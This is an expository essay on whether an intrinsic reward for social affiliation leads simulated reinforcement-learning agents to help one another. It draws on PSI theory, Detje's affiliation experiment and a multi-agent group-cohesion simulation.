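# Can a Reward for Social Affiliation Make Simulated Agents Help One Another?

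## The question and the terms it turns on

An affiliation reward is a number that a simulated agent generates for itself when other agents accept it, stay close to it or are on good terms with it. Some designers of simulated societies give their agents this reward, with no payoff for the group's success, and expect them to start helping one another, as people do favours for those whose company they want. It is less clear whether the reward has this effect on programs. Designers have based it on quite different things, and some versions come close to rewarding help directly while calling it affiliation.

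In a simulated world with two hungry agents, one may have food while the other is closer to starving and would benefit more from it. If the agent with food gets reward only by eating, it has no reason to share unless sharing brings it food later, so a designer who wants it to share in other cases has to give it another reason to.

An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting and tries to get more of. Many simulated agents learn from rewards by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe one common procedure, Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate, for every action in every situation, of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it moves that estimate part of the way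 towards the sum of the reward it just received and its highest estimate for any action in the new situation. Because the other agent's hunger is not part of this calculation, a food holder that tries both eating and giving many times ends with a high estimate for eating and a low one for giving, and so it eats.

Rewards are usually divided into two kinds. An extrinsic reward comes from the task, such as a point for every apple an agent collects. An intrinsic reward arises inside the agent, from its own needs or motives. The terms come from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow argued that monkeys must have a built-in drive to manipulate objects, since they worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that no firm computational feature separates the two kinds, because all of an animal's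 reward signals arise inside the animal. This includes the signal for food, which depends on how full the animal already is.

The same article describes how engineers often build an inner need. A program monitors some variable, such as fuel level, and rewards the agent whenever the shortage shrinks. A need for company can work the same way, with a level that falls while the agent is alone and a reward whenever the level rises. But "intrinsic" refers only to where the reward comes from. A designer could write "give food to others" into an agent's inner needs, and the reward for doing so would be as intrinsic as a reward for reducing hunger.

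### Paying for help directly

Researchers usually get agents to cooperate by giving them an explicit cooperative reward, meaning one defined in terms of helping, the team's score or another agent's payoff. These rewards do not involve affiliation.

The simplest version gives every agent the same team score. *s³* (2026) does this for teams of agents that generate text while solving problems. The team scores 0 unless at least one member reaches the correct answer. If one does, the team scores 1, minus up to 0.25 depending on how much of its text allowance it used, so a successful team that uses half its allowance scores 0.875. *s³* uses the team's best outcome rather than an average because an average would reward each agent for being right itself, which encourages the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. So even when a reward is explicit, its exact definition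 affects what kind of cooperation the agents learn.

A well-known weakness of shared scores is that an agent cannot tell whether its own action or a teammate's raised the score. Some agents then stop contributing, which Du and colleagues list as the "lazy agent" problem.

A softer version mixes an agent's own payoff with the group's:

reward = (1 − a) × own payoff + a × group mean

The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the agent's reward depends only on its own payoff, to 1, where it depends only on the group's average payoff. If the holder loses 2 points by giving away the food and the hungrier agent gains 6, the holder's own payoff is −2 and the mean for the pair is +2. Giving then yields a reward of −1 when *a* is 0.25 and +1 when *a* is 0.75, and the holder does better to give than to keep the food once *a* exceeds 0.5. In a group of seven where the other five gain nothing, the mean falls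 to 4/7, and *a* has to exceed about 0.78 for the holder to do better by giving.

OpenAI used this formula for its agents in Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the weight "team spirit". OpenAI aimed for a weight of 1 but set it lower early in training, which gave each agent a clearer signal about its own fighting skills.

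In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward agents must share before they cooperate. They trained agents selfishly, then raised the share of reward the agents exchanged. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow only if some remain on the patch. Collective reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and split the rest among the others, and 540 when it kept 29%. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, agents could keep about 25% and still cooperate. These thresholds correspond to *a* of roughly 0.82 in Commons Harvest and 0.88 in Clean Up, which is a lot of concern for the group. They apply to agents that had already learned selfish habits. Agents that had never met others learned to cooperate while keeping somewhat more.

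One agent in Clean Up learned to clean full-time and harvested no apples. Its reward included a share of every apple the others picked, but an observer who saw only its behaviour might call it selfless.

Du and colleagues call this kind of payoff mixing "intrinsic motivation", and sometimes "altruism", because the agent responds to more than its own game score. That usage is common in the field but confusing here, because a formula that contains the other agents' payoffs already gives the agent a reason to help them. Success with such a formula shows that agents can learn to do what they are rewarded for. That is useful, but it leaves open whether a need for company would have the same effect. Part of the appeal of an affiliation reward is that a need for company looks like a smaller assumption than a built-in concern for everybody's score. Researchers who model the emergence of cooperation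 prefer, in a phrase Du and colleagues report, "the minimal set of maximally general priors".

### What psychologists mean by affiliation

Henry Murray included affiliation in his list of human needs in 1938, and David McClelland later made it one of three central motives, along with achievement and power. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* defines affiliation in McClelland's sense as the need to establish and maintain positive relationships with others. According to Schultheiss and Koellner (2021), people with a strong need for affiliation find close, harmonious contact satisfying. Neither description includes the other person's welfare.

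Murray distinguished affiliation from nurturance, the need to look after others. Chierchia, Przyrembel and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating Motivation*, similarly distinguish affiliation, the need to be liked or to belong, from care. They asked people to sort words under seven motives and mapped the results. Care and affiliation were near each other on the map, but affiliation lay closer to fear. This fits an older view that people who seek affiliation are anxious about rejection. However, the results are evidence of how people group words, and only indirect evidence of how they behave.

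*The Arousal Effect of Exclusionary and Inclusionary Situations on Social Affiliation Motivation* proposes that people with a strong need for affiliation will help a group in order to win and keep its acceptance, but notes that this link has been studied too little. *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas* distinguishes people who enjoy being considerate from those who mainly want to be popular, and predicts more cooperation only from the considerate ones. If that prediction is right, how much a reward for affiliation increases helping will depend largely on which of these motives the designer copies. The desire to be popular is easier to turn into a number, since a program can count signs of approval.

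Designers of artificial agents have used the affiliation motive for other effects. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* describes affiliation-motivated individuals as sometimes choosing easier or less valuable goals, which keeps them out of public competition and conflict. A food holder built on that model might avoid a fight over food, but that doesn't mean it would hand the food over.

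### Help, its cost and its motive

Costly help is an act that benefits another agent but deprives the helper of something it needs. Giving away food while hungry is an example. A friendly wave to a neighbour is not costly help if the agent loses nothing by waving.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* quotes a stricter standard, which social scientists use for what they call behavioural altruism. It requires the helper to give something up with no foreseeable way of being compensated. An agent that learns from reward could hardly ever meet this standard, because it keeps up a behaviour only if the behaviour is rewarded. The sacrifice therefore has to be measured in something other than reward, such as food, health or time. A holder that gives up food and gains affiliation has made a sacrifice in this sense, even if its total reward went up.

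The philosophical debate about altruism is mostly about motives. On the encyclopedia's standard account, a person is an altruist if at least some of their ultimate desires, the things they want for their own sake, are for another's well-being. An egoist may perform the same acts but want the other's well-being only as a means. For example, someone who shares lunch just to have company at the table has still helped. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, therefore use "helper" for any organism whose behaviour raises another's reproductive success, whatever causes that behaviour.

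Piccinini and Schulz also ask where a desire came from, which matters for learning agents. An organism may start out helping because it gets rewarded and end up with a desire for the other's good that no longer depends on the reward. They count such a desire as altruistic in content but egoistic in origin, since learning from reward evolved to serve the learner. They exclude reflexes, so a cow that releases milk in response to touch is neither selfish nor generous.

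A simple simulated agent probably does not have desires in any of these senses, but an experimenter can establish whether it helps, what it gives up by helping, and which part of its reward produces the help. Even if an affiliation reward passed every test on those points, the agent would still be closer to the person who shares lunch to have company than to the philosophers' altruist.

### What the reward can respond to

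"Affiliation" covers at least four designs, and the food holder's situation is different under each.

An agent may receive affiliation reward from acceptance signals, which are signs from other agents that it is welcome. PSI theory, a computational theory of motivation, uses such signals. An agent with something to share then has a reason to share it if sharing brings these signals, but it has an equally good reason to do anything else that brings them.

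Other designers reward friendly acts directly, by marking certain ready-made behaviours, perhaps including giving food, as satisfying the need for affiliation. The agent with food gives it away because the designer listed giving as a rewarded behaviour, and the hungry agent's response may not matter.

Some learning systems reward an agent for acknowledgement or closeness, meaning that another agent responds to it or is nearby. With such a reward, the agent holding the food could stand next to the starving agent, eat, and still be rewarded.

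The remaining design makes an agent's reward depend on another agent's condition, so that the first agent gains when the second becomes less hungry. Researchers often describe this as empathy, and it gives by far the most direct reason to share. Arguably it is not affiliation, because the first agent would gain from the second's meal even if the two never met and the second never learned who had sent the food. In Murray's terms it is closer to nurturance, and its structure resembles the payoff-mixing formula with hunger in place of points.

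Some designers use simulated evolution to select the reward instead of choosing it by hand. The resulting reward still has to respond to something, and the same questions apply to it.

### Three checks

The cost check is whether helping takes away anything the helper needs, which can be harder to judge than it looks. Willis and colleagues also tested a world of five agents and several kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split equally among all five. An agent that eats green instead of red therefore gets 0.4 of a point and seems to give up 0.6 for the group. But each mushroom eaten makes more of its own colour grow, and every agent benefits later when the others eat green too. Over a whole run, green was the better choice even for a purely selfish agent, which the researchers had not seen from the rules alone.

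A design fails the definition check if the definition of its reward already names the help. The full-time river cleaner passes the cost check, since it goes without apples, but fails this one because its reward formula includes other agents' apples. A reward for "friendly acts" also fails if giving food is on the list of friendly acts. A design that fails can still be useful, but it cannot provide evidence that a social need produces help, because the help was an input to the experiment.

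The substitution check has two parts. The experimenter first runs an ablation, a control run without the affiliation reward. If the agents still share, something else was behind the sharing, such as the prospect of getting food back. The experimenter then restores the reward and adds an easier source of affiliation, such as a third agent that greets the others whether or not they share. If sharing stops, it was only a way to get company.

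Psychologists have tried something similar on people. The encyclopedia describes experiments by Daniel Batson and his colleagues that tested whether people who feel empathy help for the other person's sake. In one, volunteers read notes from a lonely student and could offer to spend time with her. Volunteers prompted to imagine her feelings offered more help even when they believed nobody would know if they refused, so fear of disapproval did not explain the difference. In another, volunteers watched a woman receive electric shocks and could take her place. Those who felt empathy for her tended to agree even when they were free to leave, but this pattern did not hold once the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful. Critics also replied that leaving may not end the distress of having seen her, so it may not have been a real alternative. A simulation avoids part of this difficulty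 because the experimenter can delete a motive and see exactly how much reward each alternative gives.

An agent whose reward counts only acceptance ought to fail the second half of the substitution check, because it has no reason to give up food for acceptance it can get by greeting others. It can keep helping if greetings are a poor substitute for sharing, most obviously because the other agents welcome those who share and turn away those who do not. In that case, the sharing depends on how the others give acceptance. They may have learned to respond this way, but if the designer programmed them to welcome whoever brings food, the system still contains an instruction to help, in the rule for giving acceptance rather than in the reward itself.

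## Affiliation as a need for signs of acceptance

Around 2000, psychologists at the University of Bamberg proposed an affiliation reward based on acceptance. Dietrich Dörner had developed PSI theory, which describes how needs, emotions and thinking work together in people, and his group had turned much of it into a program that could look after itself in a simulated world. The group wanted to give the program a need for signs of acceptance and put several copies together. They expected the copies to learn to help one another, because each would give signs of acceptance only when one of its own needs had gone down.

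### How a PSI agent decides what to do

Dörner, Schaub and Detje, in *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), describe the agent as a steam engine on wheels. It lives on an island, where it burns oil from sunflowers and hazelnuts, drinks from puddles and must avoid falling rocks. They picture each of its needs as a tank. The water tank drains as the engine runs, and the agent's thirst depends on the gap between the current level and the set value it tries to maintain.

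Some of the tanks hold information. The certainty tank fills when events turn out as the agent predicted and drains when they surprise it. The competence tank fills when the agent gets something done, including satisfying any other need, and drains while a need persists. An agent low on competence hesitates and plans longer before acting.

Several tanks are usually low at once, and the agent can pursue only one need at a time. In the simplest version of the theory, it picks the need with the highest motive strength:

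motive strength = size of the need × expected chance of satisfying it

If an agent has a thirst of 0.8 and a 50% chance of finding water, its motive to drink has a strength of 0.40. A hunger of 0.6 with a 90% chance of finding food gives 0.54, so the agent looks for food even though its thirst is greater. Detje's *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* ("Introducing an Affiliation Need in PSI") adds the time remaining and the current surroundings to the calculation. The selected intention also weakens the others, so the agent doesn't switch tasks whenever the numbers shift slightly.

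The agent learns from a running record of what it perceives and does. Most of the record fades quickly, but when a need falls or rises, the agent strengthens the entries that came just before. A clearing where it once ate hazelnuts becomes a place to go when it is hungry. Refilling a tank therefore works as an intrinsic reward. Weak memories fade faster than strong ones. In an example from Dörner and colleagues, a link with a strength of 0.9 drops to about 0.89 in one unit of time, while one with a strength of 0.2 drops to 0.14.

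### A tank for acceptance

The group planned an affiliation tank that would work like the one for water. It would leak slowly, and the agent would refill it by receiving legitimacy signals, or L-signals. The term comes from the economist Kenneth Boulding, who also called them "ok signals". Among people, examples include smiles and hugs. Someone who receives these signals can infer that the group welcomes them and would help them if necessary. Anti-L-signals, which are signs of rejection, would drain the tank further.

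An agent in trouble can also send a begging signal. *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI*, a plan by Dörner, Levi and colleagues for joint research with computer scientists in Stuttgart, defines this as the announcement of a possible L-signal. The beggar in effect promises to be grateful, which in PSI means sending L-signals to whoever satisfies its need.

PSI agents would learn where to get L-signals the same way they learn where to find hazelnuts. If a lonely agent meets another that gives it plenty of L-signals, it will seek out that agent whenever its tank runs low. Dörner and colleagues jokingly call this falling in love. People also learn to treat new things as L-signals. Dörner and colleagues give the example of a punk who feels good on seeing someone else with a Mohawk.

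### From acceptance to help

The argument that this need will lead to help has five steps:

1. Every agent needs L-signals.
2. An agent sends L-signals only when one of its own needs has gone down.
3. An agent can therefore obtain L-signals by satisfying another agent's need.
4. Agents can learn that this works.
5. They will therefore learn to help one another.

The affiliation tank has no direct connection to food or to another agent's hunger, so the reward itself passes the definition check. Any kind of help can earn L-signals, and the agents have to find out for themselves what others need. Detje expected social norms to develop as agents learned which acts bring L-signals and which bring anti-L-signals.

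However, the argument relies heavily on the designers' choice of rule for when agents send L-signals. A need for company doesn't imply this rule, since people also welcome others for being funny or familiar. The rule is less specific than an instruction to welcome whoever brings food, because it leaves open what kind of help will work. But the two have nearly the same effect on a hungry agent, so if PSI agents did share food, the design would be part of the reason.

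Under this rule, an agent sends L-signals when its need goes down, regardless of who or what was responsible. An agent that finds a puddle and drinks from it will also send L-signals, and other agents can perceive them. An agent low on affiliation could therefore fill its affiliation tank by following a good forager around and contributing nothing.

Dörner and colleagues write that the affiliation need produces altruistic behaviour if agents can get L-signals (signs of acceptance) only by satisfying other agents' needs. The rule for sending L-signals doesn't guarantee this condition. A designer could make agents send L-signals only to those who had helped them, but the program would then have to recognise helpers and reward them, which is very close to building the help into the design.

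Two agents might even meet their need for affiliation without sharing food. In PSI theory, receiving L-signals indirectly raises an agent's competence, and a rise in competence makes an agent send L-signals. Taken literally, these rules would let two lonely agents keep each other's tanks full by exchanging signals. The group describes each agent's supply of L-signals as limited, which would slow the exchange, but gives no rule for what limits it. Learned signals are another possible shortcut. If agents come to respond to a shared uniform as they do to a smile, standing among others who wear it takes fewer resources than feeding them.

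An agent can fake or withhold gratitude only if it sends L-signals by choice rather than by reflex. The German papers sometimes use the verb *absondern*, "to secrete", which suggests a reflex. If sending is a choice, an agent could send L-signals to another that has done nothing for it, hoping to get some back. It could also beg, eat what a helper brings and send nothing in return. Helpers might learn to avoid such a cheat, since PSI agents learn which individuals are good sources of L-signals, but the cheat could move on to agents that had not met it.

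Learning to help would also be difficult for the program as it stood. An agent would have to respond to another's need, obtain the right thing, hand it over and connect the L-signal with what it had done. If the signal came late, the most recent entries in the agent's record would be about something else. The version that Detje tested on its own could take, suck, shake, sieve and hammer objects, but it had no action for giving them to anyone.

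Detje also reports that his agents seemed not to learn from failure and kept repeating actions that had failed. Based on the averages for his control group, its agents made 82 plans over 20 runs, and one plan succeeded. He had set the forgetting rate to zero, so forgetting was not the cause. An agent could still discover helping by trial and error, but a long sequence of actions is hard to find by chance.

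Even an agent that has learned all this will help only when affiliation is its strongest motive. Suppose an agent holding food has a hunger of 0.3. Eating is certain to satisfy that hunger, so the motive to eat has a strength of 0.30. If the agent's need for affiliation is 0.6 and it expects a 70% chance of earning L-signals by giving the food away, the motive to give has a strength of 0.42, so it gives the food away. Once its hunger reaches 0.5, it eats the food itself.

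Eating has an advantage in this comparison because it always works, while the reward for giving depends on another agent. Most help should therefore come from agents that are well fed or very lonely. A well-fed agent gives up little, so its help barely passes the cost check. Help that involves a real sacrifice would have to come from agents lonely enough to give food away while hungry.

Dörner and colleagues planned to compare islands where food and water were plentiful with islands where they were rare and dangers were common. They noted that willingness to help matters especially on the harsh islands, but warned that social ties might break down there and each agent might look after only itself, because social needs compete with all the others. They quoted Bertolt Brecht's line that food comes first and morals afterwards.

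### Jealousy and other expected trouble

The designers thought that a need for L-signals could lead to conflict between agents. Dörner and colleagues describe a lonely green agent that depends on a red one for its L-signals. The red agent then turns to a blue one and gives it its limited supply. If the green agent could analyse the situation a little, it could work out why it no longer receives L-signals, and getting rid of the blue agent could become one of its goals.

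This plan comes from the same need and the same kind of learning that are supposed to produce help. The green agent can get more L-signals by bringing the red one hazelnuts or by removing the blue one, and it will choose whichever looks more likely to work. The blue agent might respond to an attack with anti-L-signals, which would make attacking less attractive, but it can't send any after it has been removed.

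The group also planned to look for social loafing, in which some members of a group rest at the others' expense. Another possibility was a form of groupthink. Agents that receive plenty of L-signals and satisfy their other needs well will have a high level of competence, which may make them overconfident and lead them into risky ventures beyond their abilities.

Detje points out that the need for L-signals would also make it possible to give the agents orders, since obeying them would be another way to earn the signals. An agent could then learn to be obedient instead of helpful.

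Dörner and colleagues called the need for L-signals the simplest and most elegant way they knew to create social relationships among autonomous agents. They said they did not know which kinds of relationship would result, and listed both altruism and social conflict as outcomes to investigate. They also asked whether a separate affiliation motive was necessary at all, a question that an ablation would help to answer.

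### The teddy bear experiment

The program could not yet handle more than one agent, so the first experiment with the new need did not test any of this. Detje gave a single agent an affiliation need and a teddy bear to kiss. The island had 45 places joined by 151 paths, and 80 "nucleotides", lumps of nuclear fuel that the agent was supposed to collect. He ran each condition 20 times and stopped every run after 2.5 million units of simulated life.

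The affiliation need grew a quarter as fast as hunger, and one kiss satisfied it completely. Detje added the parts one at a time. One group of agents had the need but no way to satisfy it, another could also kiss but had no bear, a third had one bear, and a fourth had eight. He placed the single bear at the starting point so that every agent would come across it. To keep the number of objects the same, he had it replace a clump of grass that affected no need.

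| Condition | Successful moves between places | Motive changes | Successful manipulations of objects | Breakdowns | Mean affiliation need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No affiliation need | 113.60 | 12.80 | 97.30 | 6.75 | 0.00 |
| Need only | 127.85 | 4.25 | 90.35 | 6.85 | 52.00 |
| Need and kissing, no teddy | 125.80 | 3.55 | 89.95 | 6.65 | 52.50 |
| Need and kissing, one teddy | 138.35 | 9.55 | 111.20 | 6.40 | 38.30 |
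| Need and kissing, eight teddies | 125.15 | 14.50 | 118.15 | 6.00 | 28.25 |

All figures are averages per run. A motive change here means the agent switched from one need to another without satisfying any need.

Agents that had the need but no way to satisfy it moved around more than the control group, but they handled fewer objects and did not visit more distinct places. According to Detje, they learned that the objects they knew did not satisfy the new need, so they kept looking elsewhere. Motive changes fell from 12.80 to 4.25 because the affiliation need rose to its maximum and then kept controlling the agents' behaviour.

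That is somewhat surprising given the formula for motive strength. An agent that has never satisfied a need should expect little success, and this low expectation should let other needs take priority. Evidently the expectation did not fall far enough. The agents did not suffer much in other ways, however. They broke down about as often as the control group, and their average hunger did not differ significantly.

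With one bear on the island, the agents travelled the most and visited the most places, which Detje attributes to their search for the bear they had met at the start. With eight bears, they moved less and kissed more successfully, and the mean affiliation need fell to 28.25. They also broke down slightly less often than the control group, even though they had an extra need to satisfy.

Detje included another group with eight bears but no affiliation need, for which the bears were merely objects to handle. Comparing the groups, he concluded that neither the need nor the bears alone explained how much the agents moved. The need made agents travel more when there were no bears to satisfy it and less when there were eight.

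He also checked whether chance could explain the results by rerunning three of the conditions with 20 new random seeds each. Each repeat differed significantly from the original group on only one of 44 measurements, which is no more than chance would produce, so the larger differences in the table are probably real. He writes in his summary that the agents with an unsatisfiable need collected the most nucleotides, but in his own figures they averaged 22.30, compared with 25.65 for the control group.

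The experiment shows that a PSI agent with an affiliation need changes its behaviour and can satisfy the need when its world contains a suitable object. But the island had no other agent for it to help. The bear did not send L-signals in the sense of the theory either, because it had no needs whose satisfaction could trigger them. It accepted kisses unconditionally, which makes it an example of the easy source of affiliation that the substitution check requires. A more informative experiment would add a hungry second agent to the island and test whether the first still brought it food while the bear was available.

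### Several agents, and signals from within

Dörner and colleagues planned next to simulate a three-dimensional island where several PSI agents could see one another and exchange L-signals, anti-L-signals and begging signals. They planned to vary the island and the agents' strength, speed, memory and temperament. They were still developing the simulator when they described these plans.

Dörner continued to work on simulations. In *The Mice' War and Peace* (2005), he and Jürgen Gerdes used simulated evolution to fit the settings of PSI's emotions and motives to an environment, which did not test whether a need for L-signals leads agents to help one another. A 2006 simulation dealt with the mental and emotional effects of overcrowding. A 2022 simulation put PSI agents with an affiliation need into two groups, but it tied the need to friendly acts.

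Joscha Bach, who built a new version of the architecture called MicroPsi, set out a revised theory in a 2009 book. In it, an agent receives external L-signals from other agents, as in Dörner's design, but also generates internal ones when it fulfils a social norm. How much affiliation an agent needs varies between individuals and depends partly on its early experiences.

Internal L-signals could solve a problem with the original design, in which an agent has no social reason to help if nobody will respond. An agent that has adopted a norm of sharing could leave food for a stranger it will never meet and still fill its affiliation tank. It would also depend less on the recipient's gratitude, and a third agent that greeted everyone would be less likely to distract it from sharing. But whether it helped would depend on its norms. If the designer supplied the norm of sharing, the help was part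 of the design from the start. An agent that learned its norms from other agents' approval might learn to keep food from outsiders, if those agents approved of that.

In Bach's account, an agent that hears a request for help can expect L-signals for helping, but the request also increases its need for affiliation. This leaves the agent worse off until it does something about it, which makes helping more attractive. Walking away before the beggar can ask again may also become attractive, much as Batson's volunteers could leave instead of watching a woman receive shocks. An experimenter could test which the agent prefers by varying how far it has to go to get out of earshot.

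## Affiliation rewards attached to friendly acts

Dörner's group wanted to know how several PSI agents with a need for acceptance would treat one another. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) describes a simulation of this kind, built at the Freie Universität Berlin, with a different source of reward. Its agents refill their affiliation tank by completing acts that the program treats as social, such as giving another agent food or healing its injuries, without having to wait for a sign that the other agent welcomes them.

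Volkmer and Alsabah conclude that needs for affiliation, certainty and competence lead agents to behave altruistically towards their own group. They call this behaviour emergent, but how much of it could be emergent depends on what they had already built into the reward.

### The map, the agents and their needs

The agents live on a map of hexagonal tiles. There are two groups of ten, each with a home territory, and a contested area between the territories where food appears at random. Agents may walk anywhere, including into the other group's territory. They know nothing about the map at first, but they remember where they found food or got hurt.

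Every agent has five need tanks, for pain avoidance, energy (food), affiliation, certainty and competence. The last four leak by about 0.005 per time step. The target level is about 0.8 for energy, affiliation and certainty, so an affiliation tank filled to its target would empty in roughly 160 steps. A run lasts 5,000 steps, so agents need company repeatedly. The target for competence is 1, so the leak keeps agents below it most of the time. An agent that runs out of energy loses one point of health per step.

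Volkmer and Alsabah wrote all of the agents' action plans in advance. An agent can explore, look for food, eat, attack, flee, give food, heal another agent or exchange information. It cannot invent new plans, but it learns from experience how often each existing plan succeeds and how much reward to expect from it. At first, it expects each plan to succeed every time.

A hungry agent that has found nothing in the places it knows can call for food. The call reaches every agent within four tiles, and the caller waits five time steps for a response. An agent with food in its storage can walk over and hand some to the caller. If nobody comes, the caller's plan fails. Calls for healing work similarly, but the helper restores a random number of health points. Agents can also call for help when attacked, or ask for information. When two agents exchange information, they either tell each other about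 ten random tiles or pass on an opinion of a third agent.

### How an agent chooses a plan

The agent first works out how strongly each need presses on it:

need pressure = max(0, target level − current level) × weight

Pain avoidance has a weight of 3, energy 2, and the other needs 1. A shortfall of 0.2 in energy therefore counts as much as a shortfall of 0.4 in affiliation. In Detje's program, by contrast, hunger and pain had the same weight as certainty and competence.

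The agent then estimates what each plan would do for all of its needs together:

preliminary strength = sum over all needs of (need pressure × expected effect on that need)

In the simplest version of PSI theory, an agent compares its needs one at a time. Summing across needs instead gives a plan credit for everything it achieves. Detje describes a similar idea, in which PSI merges intentions that one plan can serve. For example, going to a restaurant with friends can satisfy hunger, thirst and affiliation in one evening.

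Two adjustments follow:

motive strength = (preliminary strength + urgency) × (½ × competence level + ½ × chance of success)

Urgency is a bonus for plans that suit the moment, such as collecting food that the agent happens to pass. A call for healing makes healing the caller more urgent. The last factor makes agents less inclined to do things that have failed before, and weakens all their motives when their competence is low.

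The agent carries out the plan with the highest motive strength. To stop it from switching back and forth, Volkmer and Alsabah require a new plan to beat the current one by more than 0.02.

### What each act earns

The designers set the effect of each plan on each need by hand. These are the values that matter most for helping:

| Completed plan | Energy | Affiliation | Certainty | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
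| Give food | 0 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Heal another agent | 0 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Exchange information | 0 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Get food by calling for it | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Eat from storage or a known food source | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Explore | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Attack | 0 | −0.25 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

Giving food, healing and exchanging information all earn the same basic amount of affiliation. The giver of food receives twice as much affiliation as the agent it feeds. An agent that tries to give food and fails loses 0.22 of affiliation, slightly more than it would have gained by succeeding. It also loses some certainty and competence.

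The affiliation reward also depends on how well two agents get on. Each agent keeps a social score *s* for every agent it has met, from −1 for the worst enemy to 1 for the best friend. Members of the same group start at about 0.75. Members of different groups start at about −0.9 in one version of the simulation and −0.5 in another. A friendly act raises the score by 0.1, and an attack lowers it by 0.1.

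The program multiplies the affiliation earned or lost by *s* + 1. An agent gains 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 of affiliation for feeding a friend with a score of 0.75, and 0.02 for feeding an enemy with a score of −0.9. Feeding the friend earns 17.5 times as much, even if the food and the recipient's hunger are identical. The penalty for attacking also shrinks, from about 0.44 for the friend to 0.025 for the enemy.

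For an attack, the program also multiplies the gain in certainty by −*s*³. Volkmer and Alsabah reason that attacking an enemy confirms what the agent already believed about the relationship, while attacking a friend contradicts it. An attack on an agent with a score of −0.9 adds about 0.26 to certainty, and an attack on a friend with a score of 0.75 removes about 0.15.

Volkmer and Alsabah say that they chose both scaling functions intuitively and that psychological research does not directly support them. So if agents favour their own group, that is partly because the designers gave them friendlier starting scores for fellow members and made the reward for helping increase with friendship.

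### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent is short of affiliation by 0.3 and of certainty and competence by 0.2 each. It is neither hungry nor hurt, and the example leaves out urgency.

For a friend with a score of 0.75, the preliminary strength of giving food is:

0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.135

The same calculation for other plans and other relationships gives:

| Plan | Friend (*s* = 0.75) | Moderate enemy (*s* = −0.5) | Bitter enemy (*s* = −0.9) |
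| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give food | 0.135 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Exchange information | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| Attack | −0.091 | 0.041 | 0.114 |
| Explore | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

If the agent expects every plan to succeed, the last factor in the formula is 0.9 for all of them, so the order stays the same.

The agent prefers to give food to a nearby friend who needs it and to attack a nearby bitter enemy. Above a score of about −0.6, it prefers giving food to attacking, so a moderate enemy is more likely to be fed than attacked. But with a moderate enemy nearby, the agent prefers exploring to either, and without a call for help to add urgency, it would walk on. In this example, it gives food only to agents with a score above about 0.33.

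If the certainty gained from an attack grew in proportion to −*s* instead of −*s*³, giving food would overtake attacking at about −0.46, and the agent would prefer attacking the moderate enemy to feeding it. The milder version of the simulation starts the two groups at −0.5, between this threshold and the one for −*s*³, so the choice of scaling function, which was made by intuition, could change which plan looks better at a first meeting.

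Scores also drift towards zero when agents have no contact, and negative scores shrink by 0.08% per step. An enemy's score that starts at −0.9 reaches −0.6 after about 500 steps, a tenth of a run. The agent in the example would then prefer feeding the enemy to attacking it, but would still prefer exploring to either.

Gossip can work faster, because the published formula gives a weight of 80% to a new opinion that an agent hears about somebody it already knows. An agent that rates a friend at 0.75 and hears a rating of −0.5 lowers its own rating to −0.25, even though the friend has done nothing. Its motive to feed that friend falls from 0.135 to 0.075, below its motive to explore.

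### When the affiliation tank is full

The penalty for attacking works only on an agent that is short of affiliation. If the agent's affiliation tank is full, the need pressure is zero, so the formula multiplies the expected loss by zero.

If an agent lacks only competence, by 0.2, attacking has a preliminary strength of 0.07, exploring 0.05 and giving food 0.02. The social score affects only affiliation and certainty, and the agent lacks neither, so it would attack a friend as readily as an enemy. Volkmer and Alsabah deliberately made a successful attack the largest source of competence, and agents often want more competence because their target for it is high.

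An agent that attacks a friend loses about 0.44 of affiliation, which gives it a strong reason to look for company. The injured friend is within reach, and healing that friend would restore about 0.33. The reward for healing does not depend on who caused the injury, so an agent can gain competence by wounding a companion and then regain most of the lost affiliation by treating the wound. Some agents in the simulation did fight first and heal later. Counting only acts of healing would have overestimated how helpful they were.

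A designer could fix the first problem by letting an agent consider how empty its tank would be after an action. The agent currently considers only how empty the tank is before the action, so its need for company restrains it least when it has plenty of company.

### What giving food costs

An agent gives away food from its own storage. The designers deduct no energy for giving, so the agent is worse off only later, when it gets hungry and has less to eat.

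The agent judges a plan by the changes in its needs that it has learned to expect from that plan. Giving food doesn't immediately change the agent's energy, so it cannot learn from these signals that giving leaves it hungrier, even if this happens every time. It therefore doesn't take the later hunger into account when deciding whether to give.

An agent can still choose to eat rather than give if it is hungry enough. In the earlier example, the agent has food in storage and a hungry friend nearby. Eating from storage has a preliminary strength of 0.05 for competence, plus 0.4 times the agent's energy shortfall. Eating overtakes giving once the shortfall exceeds about 0.21, when the energy tank has fallen from 0.8 to roughly 0.59. With a neutral acquaintance, whose score is 0, the agent switches to eating at a shortfall of 0.1.

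So the agent can give food away while it is somewhat hungry, which meets the definition of costly help. A very hungry agent eats, unless it is much lonelier than the one in the example or a call makes giving more urgent. Healing requires even less sacrifice. The healer spends time walking to the patient, but the designers deduct nothing from its health or energy.

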